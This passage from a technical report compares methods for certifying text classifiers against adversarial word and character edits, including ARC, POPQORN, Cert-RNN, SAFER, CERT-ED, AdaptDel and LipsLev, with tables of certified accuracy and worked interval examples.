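Jia and colleagues tested an LSTM on a synthetic task in which it has to remember the first word of a sequence, which a network that only averages word vectors can't do. The test shows that slack doesn't have to build up with every word.

Jia and colleagues reached 100% certified accuracy with an LSTM that had a 300-dimensional state, trained on 4,000 random sequences. They trained on the ordinary loss for 50 epochs, phased in the bounds over the next 50, and continued for 17 more. Without the first phase, the network got stuck in a poor solution.

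The task may be easier for interval bounds than its size suggests, because the words in the middle carry no information. The network can learn to close the gate that admits them, and multiplying a wide interval by a number near zero makes it narrow. A sentiment classifier can't ignore the words in the middle of a review, so ARC's 71.0% on IMDB is better evidence about long texts. That evidence covers only synonym substitutions, because Zhang and colleagues did not certify deletions or duplications on IMDB.

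### Networks and edits outside the tests

All three data sets in the ARC experiments consist of film reviews, and the recurrent networks are small. The only insertions tested duplicate a word or punctuation mark. The rule language can express character insertions, deletions and swaps, but Zhang and colleagues did not use ARC to certify networks against any of them.

Those edits were the most damaging in the A3T experiments on SST2. A character-level LSTM would also read several times as many symbols per sentence, so the bounds would loosen over more steps.

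Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) that a spell-checker can easily detect character-level attacks, which makes this gap less serious in practice. But a spell-checker can also miss a typo or correct it to the wrong word, so a proof about the combined system would have to cover what the spell-checker does to every allowed string.

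### Extensions and criticism since 2021

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the ARC tables. Goyal and colleagues found that most work on defending text models uses adversarial training, so fewer researchers have worked on certification. The closest extension is a 2024 paper from the ARC group, in which Zhang and colleagues tested a one-layer transformer on SST2 against the same specification of two duplications and two synonym swaps. Their transformer has two attention heads and omits layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the vectors between steps.

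| Training | LSTM: certified | LSTM: exhaustive | Transformer: certified | Transformer: exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% | 55.1% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 0.3% | 61.5% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
| HotFlip | 0.0% | 62.0% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
| On the verifier's bounds | 55.4% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 72.7% |

The transformer trained on the bounds had 79.2% normal accuracy, one point below the LSTM, but its exhaustive accuracy was almost nine points higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers may be more robust than LSTMs or easier to verify. For networks trained on the bounds, greater robustness fits better, because the gap between certified and exhaustive accuracy is 7.9 points for the transformer and 8.6 for the LSTM, or 5.3 for the LSTM after the correction to the duplication code.

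Two recent papers criticise ARC and propose alternatives for synonym substitution. In one of them, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) write that ARC is effective only up to two substitutions. ARC's results on short sentences don't support this, since it certified 73.3% of SST2 sentences against three synonym swaps, and 72.2% against three deletions and three swaps. The ARC experiments on long reviews stop at two substitutions, so they don't settle whether the criticism holds there.

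For each input coordinate j, Bouri and Saoud's method computes an upper limit Mⱼ on how steeply an output can change with that coordinate anywhere in the input space. If the coordinates move by δⱼ, the output can change by at most the sum of Mⱼ|δⱼ|. For example, if three coordinates each have a limit of 0.5 and move by 0.2, the output changes by at most 0.3. Training adds these limits to the loss, so the network learns to be less sensitive. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB with any number of substitutions, about 16.7 points above IBP. This figure isn't directly comparable with ARC's, because Bouri and Saoud build their synonym sets differently and don't limit the number of substitutions. Their formula for LSTMs covers one step of the cell, so certifying a whole review requires chaining it through every word.

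Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity changes. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on the text-classification data set Yahoo, 23.4 points above the 2025 method. Their bound adds a second-order term to the sum of Mⱼ|δⱼ|. That sum is already a valid bound if the straight line between the two inputs stays inside the input space, because each Mⱼ holds everywhere in that space. Adding a nonnegative term cannot tighten it. By this report's own analysis, the gain must therefore come from training, which makes the network smoother, and not from a tighter certificate. A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the network's actual gradient at the original text instead of the worst-case limits.

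Both methods handle only substitutions. Lin and Hong tested their interval-splitting method on pen strokes and on images cut into sequences, not on text.

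## How these bounds compare with other kinds of certificate

ARC proves its results with certainty, but it works only for recurrent networks, and its intervals can be loose. Some other verifiers bound recurrent networks with tighter shapes than intervals but take far longer. Randomised smoothing works on any network, but its guarantee is statistical. Lipschitz certificates need only one run of the network, but the version for text covers only small convolutional classifiers.

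### Tighter shapes for recurrent networks

POPQORN (Ko et al., 2019) bounds each product in an LSTM between two sloping planes. It proves that the label stays the same when a word's embedding moves by up to a given distance in any direction, rather than certifying specific edits. To compare it with ARC, Zhang and colleagues set that limit to the largest distance between a word and any of its synonyms, allowed up to three synonym swaps, and ran both verifiers on the first 100 sentences of SST2.

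| Verifier | Certified, ARC-trained network | Certified, normally trained network | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 67% | 5% | 0.17 seconds |
| POPQORN | 22% | 28% | 12.7 minutes |

POPQORN crashed on 45 of the 100 sentences for the ARC-trained network and on one sentence for the other network. It certified 40% of the 55 sentences it finished for the ARC-trained network. Even if it had certified every sentence it crashed on, it would only have tied with ARC.

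On the normally trained network, planes certified more than five times as many sentences as intervals. Training against interval bounds narrows a network's intervals, which largely removes the advantage of a tighter shape. Planes are therefore most useful for a network that someone else has already trained, but certifying the full SST2 test set of 1,821 sentences at POPQORN's speed would take 16 days.

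The two verifiers worked on the same networks and sentences, but not on exactly the same edits. POPQORN's region contains every point within the chosen distance, including many that are far from any synonym. *Cert-RNN*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, also describes POPQORN as handling a change to only one word, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they made it cover three words.

Cert-RNN uses zonotopes, which keep track of the unknowns that values share. It computes affine steps exactly and bounds each product or activation function between two parallel planes. In the gated toy cell from the section on ARC, the product is g · h, with g = 1 − h/4 and h in [1, 2], so it lies between the parallel lines 0.25h + 0.5 and 0.25h + 0.5625. The state after "movie" is therefore in [4.75, 5.0625], and its true range is [4.75, 5]. This bound is tight enough to prove the label, but the interval bound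 of [4.5, 5.5] was not.

Du and colleagues report larger certified distances than POPQORN's on every network they tried, generally in less time, and their method can also handle changes to every position at once. Their tests use embeddings that move by a set distance, and they list word substitution as a future extension. Zhang and colleagues write that ARC could use zonotopes in place of intervals, but they report no experiment. One difficulty is the join, because the smallest shape that contains two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope. A verifier would have to enclose both in a larger zonotope, and would lose some of the shared unknowns each time it joins two edit histories.

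### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the label with the most votes. Two similar texts produce many of the same copies, so their vote shares can't differ by much. If the winning label has a large enough lead, no small edit can change the result. Computing the exact vote shares would require running the network on every possible copy, so the method estimates them from a sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence.

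SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes its copies of a text by replacing words with random synonyms. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on IMDB reviews, using bidirectional LSTMs and SAFER's own synonym sets. They set the chance of a wrong SAFER certificate at 1%.

| Training | Swaps allowed | Certified by ARC | Certified by SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 1 | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Random edits | 2 | 0.1% | 89.7% |
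| ARC | 1 | 82.0% | 87.2% |
| ARC | 2 | 79.6% | 86.7% |

The usual comparison is on the ARC-trained network, where SAFER reaches 86.7% and ARC reaches 79.6%. SAFER does even better on a network trained with random edits, so the gap at two swaps is about ten points when each method is used with the network on which it does best.

The two columns measure different things, even though the weights, reviews and edits are the same. ARC certifies the LSTM itself. SAFER certifies a vote over random copies of each review, so its guarantee applies only if the user deploys the vote, which takes thousands of runs per review. A 1% error rate also allows, on average, up to ten wrong certificates per 1,000 reviews. SAFER gives the better result for a user who accepts those terms and needs only synonyms, but it doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

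### Smoothing over insertions and deletions

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one that built ARC) extends smoothing to four kinds of word edit: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It pads every text to a fixed length. It represents a deletion by replacing the word's embedding with zeros, as if it were padding, and then moving that blank to the end. It represents an insertion by overwriting an embedding at the end with the new word's embedding and then moving it into place. Both edits become a change to some embeddings plus a permutation, and the noise has one part for the embeddings and another for the permutation.

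The size of a permutation is the total distance the words move. Deleting "to" from "to the movie" moves the blank two places and the other two words one place each, for a total of 4. The certified limit is the length of the input times the winner's lead in the vote, so with three positions it can't exceed 3, and the deletion can't be certified however confident the network is.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, generalise this. In a full input of n words, deleting the first word needs a total movement of 2(n − 1), which is more than n whenever n is above 2. They conclude that Text-CRS certifies no edit distance for longer texts, and leave it out of their experiments. They assume the worst case, a deletion at the start of a text that fills the input. Deleting the first word of a 100-word text padded to 256 words needs a movement of only 198, because the blank can stop where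 the padding begins. A lead of 78 percentage points would cover that part of the certificate. This exception is this report's own analysis and doesn't help with long texts.

A table in Text-CRS lists POPQORN and Cert-RNN as handling insertions and deletions. This is true only in the sense that any edit to a padded text changes its embeddings. Deleting one word shifts all the later ones, so the embedding distance to certify would be very large.

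CERT-ED has a simpler mechanism, which deletes each word at random with probability p. Consider a text and a version with one word replaced. Whenever the random deletion removes that word from both, the remaining copies are identical, and this happens with probability p. With r edits, all the edited words disappear with probability pʳ. Each label's vote share can therefore differ between the two texts by at most 1 − pʳ, and the winning label is safe if

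lead over the runner-up > 2(1 − pʳ).

The same argument covers insertions and deletions, because the two texts again match once the extra word is deleted. The certificate therefore covers any mix of up to r word insertions, deletions and substitutions, although the noise consists only of deletions. If the lead is 0.9 and p is 0.9, the condition holds for up to five edits. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate can't cover more than six edits at that deletion rate, or more than three at a rate of 0.8. A higher rate raises this limit but leaves fewer words for the network to classify, about 23 from a typical IMDB review at 0.9.

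Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained transformer RoBERTa on texts with random deletions. They used 1,000 copies of a text for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate, which holds with 95% confidence. The certified radius is the number of word edits the certificate covers.

| Data | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Deletion rate | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
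| AG News (topics) | 94.84% | 93.33% | 80% | 2 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.47% | 88.26% | 90% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 98.02% | 97.81% | 90% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.16% | 98.28% | 90% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 94.22% | 92.07% | 95% | 8 |

The median of six on the spam and LUN data is the highest possible at a 90% deletion rate, so at that rate the formula, not the network, limits the typical certificate. Sentiment is harder because a single adjective or a "not" can decide a review's label, and random deletion often removes it. Two arbitrary word edits can also turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A rewrite rule avoids this problem by listing only the replacements that a user considers harmless.

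One deletion rate doesn't suit texts of all lengths, so *AdaptDel* (2025) raises the rate for longer texts to keep about the same number of words. If the rate is 90% for a 230-word text, it is 95% for a 460-word text. This complicates the proof because inserting a word now also changes the deletion rate for the whole text. The new bound depends on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence, and the algorithm checks every combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts at each radius.

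On Yelp, IMDB, spam and LUN, adaptive rates increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier smoothing methods and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most two points. The paper highlights a gain of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of certified texts. In the CERT-ED results, each additional word edit multiplies that number by roughly 10⁷, so a gain of that size corresponds to about four more edits.

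### A cheaper, weaker guarantee

All these smoothing methods run the network thousands of times per text. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of these runs with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold on a calibration set of unlabelled inputs so that, over future inputs, the test approves a changed prediction at most 5% of the time.

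On ImageNet photographs with small numerical noise, smoothing certified 70.06% of images with 2,000 runs each. The quick test certified 56.11% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate only on images that the quick test rejects raises the share to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. False approvals could concentrate in one group, such as very short messages, while the overall rate stays below 5%. This guarantee is weaker than those of SAFER and CERT-ED, which limit the chance of error for each text, and much weaker than ARC's.

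Zargarbashi and colleagues also point out that a deployed classifier may receive a text that somebody has already edited, so its certificate has to cover the edits that lead back to the original. If the edit was a deletion, the certificate has to cover an insertion. ARC's certificate for "the movie" under a rule that deletes stop words covers "movie" but not "to the movie". To protect a deployed classifier against deletions, a user would have to certify the received text under a rule that inserts stop words. ARC's rule language can express such a rule, but the ARC experiments test only the forward direction, starting from clean texts. Levenshtein distance is symmetric, so CERT-ED and AdaptDel don't have this problem.

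### Limiting what one character can do

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, computes a number G such that one character edit changes the gap between two labels' scores by at most G. If the correct label leads by 3.2 and G is 1.5, two edits can reduce the lead by at most 3, so the correct label stays ahead. The check takes one run of the network, and the same G applies to every text.

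For a convolutional classifier that adds up its windows, G is a product of three factors:

- **Embedding:** the largest change that one edit can make, which is either the length of the longest embedding (for an insertion or deletion) or the largest distance between two embeddings (for a substitution).
- **Convolution:** the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights at each position in the window, since one character appears in several windows.
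- **Output:** the size of the difference between the two labels' weights.

The proof compares sequences of different lengths inside the network using a version of edit distance for lists of vectors. Leaving out a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

Ordinary training leaves G too large for verification. Normally trained networks reached 86% to 89% accuracy on SST-2 validation sentences, but G was between 129 and 2,850, and the method verified none of the sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. The resulting AG News network is 74.80% accurate, and LipsLev verifies 38.80% of articles at edit distance one and 13.93% at distance two.

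They also tested the interval method they had adapted from the 2019 work. The next table shows the network with the highest ordinary accuracy for each data set.

| Data | Exhaustive accuracy, 1 edit | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| IMDB | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
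| Fake-News (50 texts) | 86.67% | 85.33% | 85.33% | 68.67% |

This is the most direct comparison in this section because both methods certify the same networks, texts and edits, with the same kind of guarantee. LipsLev does better on AG News, and intervals do much better on IMDB, even though the networks were trained for LipsLev. On a second SST-2 network, intervals certified 33.94% and LipsLev 14.68%.

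The interval method works only at edit distance one and is no faster than checking every edited text, so its better figures have little practical value. On AG News it needed 31.5 seconds per article, while LipsLev needed less than a hundredth of a second.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also smoothed these networks with random deletions, using the 2023 method that CERT-ED extends. At distance one, smoothing verified 22.40% on SST-2, more than LipsLev, but only 4.60% on AG News. The test probably underestimates smoothing, because they appear not to have retrained the networks on texts with nine tenths of the characters missing, a step CERT-ED depends on.

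### Fixed lengths and whole alphabets

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give two reasons why they consider intervals unsuitable for edit distance. One is that IBP needs an input of fixed length, which they say restricts existing verifiers, including ARC, to replacements. But ARC also handles edits that change the text's length. Each step of a recurrent network takes one symbol and a state of fixed size, so IBP can bound every step however long the text is. They in effect acknowledge this in their introduction, which lists stop-word removal and word duplication among the edits that earlier methods handle. Their objection does apply to a verifier that puts one box around the embeddings of a whole text.

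The other reason is that the box spans the whole alphabet at every position. In ARC, however, the rule counts limit how often the network reads a whole-alphabet interval. With a budget of one insertion, the network reads at most one such interval along any path through the table, and all the other symbols are exact.

In this example, the text is "cat", the made-up embeddings are c = 0.2, a = 0 and t = 0.9, the alphabet's embeddings run from 0 to 1, and the cell computes h′ = 0.5h + x. One arbitrary character may follow any letter.

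| Insertions | After "c" | After "ca" | After "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | [0.1, 1.1] | [0.05, 1.05] | [0.475, 1.475] |

If each of the four positions gets an interval covering the whole alphabet, the final state could be anywhere in [0, 1.875]. ARC's bound is slightly more than half as wide, and it is exact for this cell if the alphabet includes letters at 0 and 1.

The objection has more force for real embeddings, which have many coordinates. Suppose each of an alphabet's 70 characters is represented by a one-hot vector, and a neuron has weight 1 for half of the characters and −1 for the rest. The neuron's value is then 1 or −1 for every real character. But the box around the alphabet lets each coordinate vary independently from 0 to 1, so the neuron's bounds are [−35, 35], as if 35 characters could share one position.

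A verifier can avoid most of this. The affine functions in an LSTM cell add a term for the symbol to a term for the state, so the verifier can compute the symbol's term for each of the 70 characters and then take the interval, which gives [−1, 1]. The alphabet is the same at every position, so the verifier needs to do this only once for the whole text. For a 300-character article and one edit of any kind, ARC would need about 2,100 interval cell runs, while the adapted interval method has to process tens of thousands of edited texts.

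This construction is original analysis, and the ARC experiments don't include arbitrary insertions. Multiplication in the gates could still widen an already wide interval until the bounds are useless. Jia and colleagues certified an LSTM on their memory task even with whole-vocabulary intervals, but that LSTM could learn to ignore the words in between, which isn't an option for a network that reads a review letter by letter.

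### Which figures can stand side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Edits | Networks | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | certain | rewrite rules with budgets | recurrent | 0.17 seconds (SST2) |
| POPQORN | certain | embedding moves by a set distance | recurrent | 12.7 minutes (SST2) |
| Cert-RNN | certain | embedding moves by a set distance | recurrent | generally less than POPQORN |
| SAFER | 99% confidence per text | synonyms | any | thousands of runs |
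| Text-CRS | statistical | four word edits, measured on embeddings | any | many noisy runs |
| CERT-ED | 95% confidence per text | any word edits up to a radius | any | 5,000 runs, 2.4 to 5.8 seconds |
| AdaptDel | statistical, per text | any word edits up to a radius | any | 5,000 runs |
| Proxy certificates | average over inputs | those of the underlying smoothing method | any | 51 runs (ImageNet) |
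| LipsLev | certain | any character edits up to a distance | convolutional | one run |

None of these papers tests ARC against LipsLev, CERT-ED or AdaptDel, so their percentages come from different networks and different edits. ARC certified 69.4% of SST2 sentences against two stop-word deletions and two duplications, while LipsLev certified 14.57% against one arbitrary character edit. Part of that gap comes from LipsLev's harder edits and weaker network, and exhaustive accuracy helps separate their effect from the looseness of the bounds. The ARC-trained network was robust on 74.6% of sentences, and ARC proved 93% of those. The LipsLev network was robust on 48.78%, and LipsLev proved 30% of those.

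CERT-ED's bounds on word edits can be converted to character edits for comparison with LipsLev. A typo inside a word is one word substitution, and adding or removing a space splits or merges words, which takes two word edits. A CERT-ED radius of two therefore covers every single-character edit. The median radius on AG News is two, so at least half the articles have that protection. Even if every misclassified article were among them, at least 43% of all articles would be both correctly classified and certified, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. CERT-ED's ordinary accuracy is also higher, at 93.33% against 74.80%. The conversion is this report's own analysis. CERT-ED's figures come from a pretrained transformer, and its certificates hold at 95% confidence for each article, while LipsLev's hold with certainty for a network with one convolutional layer.
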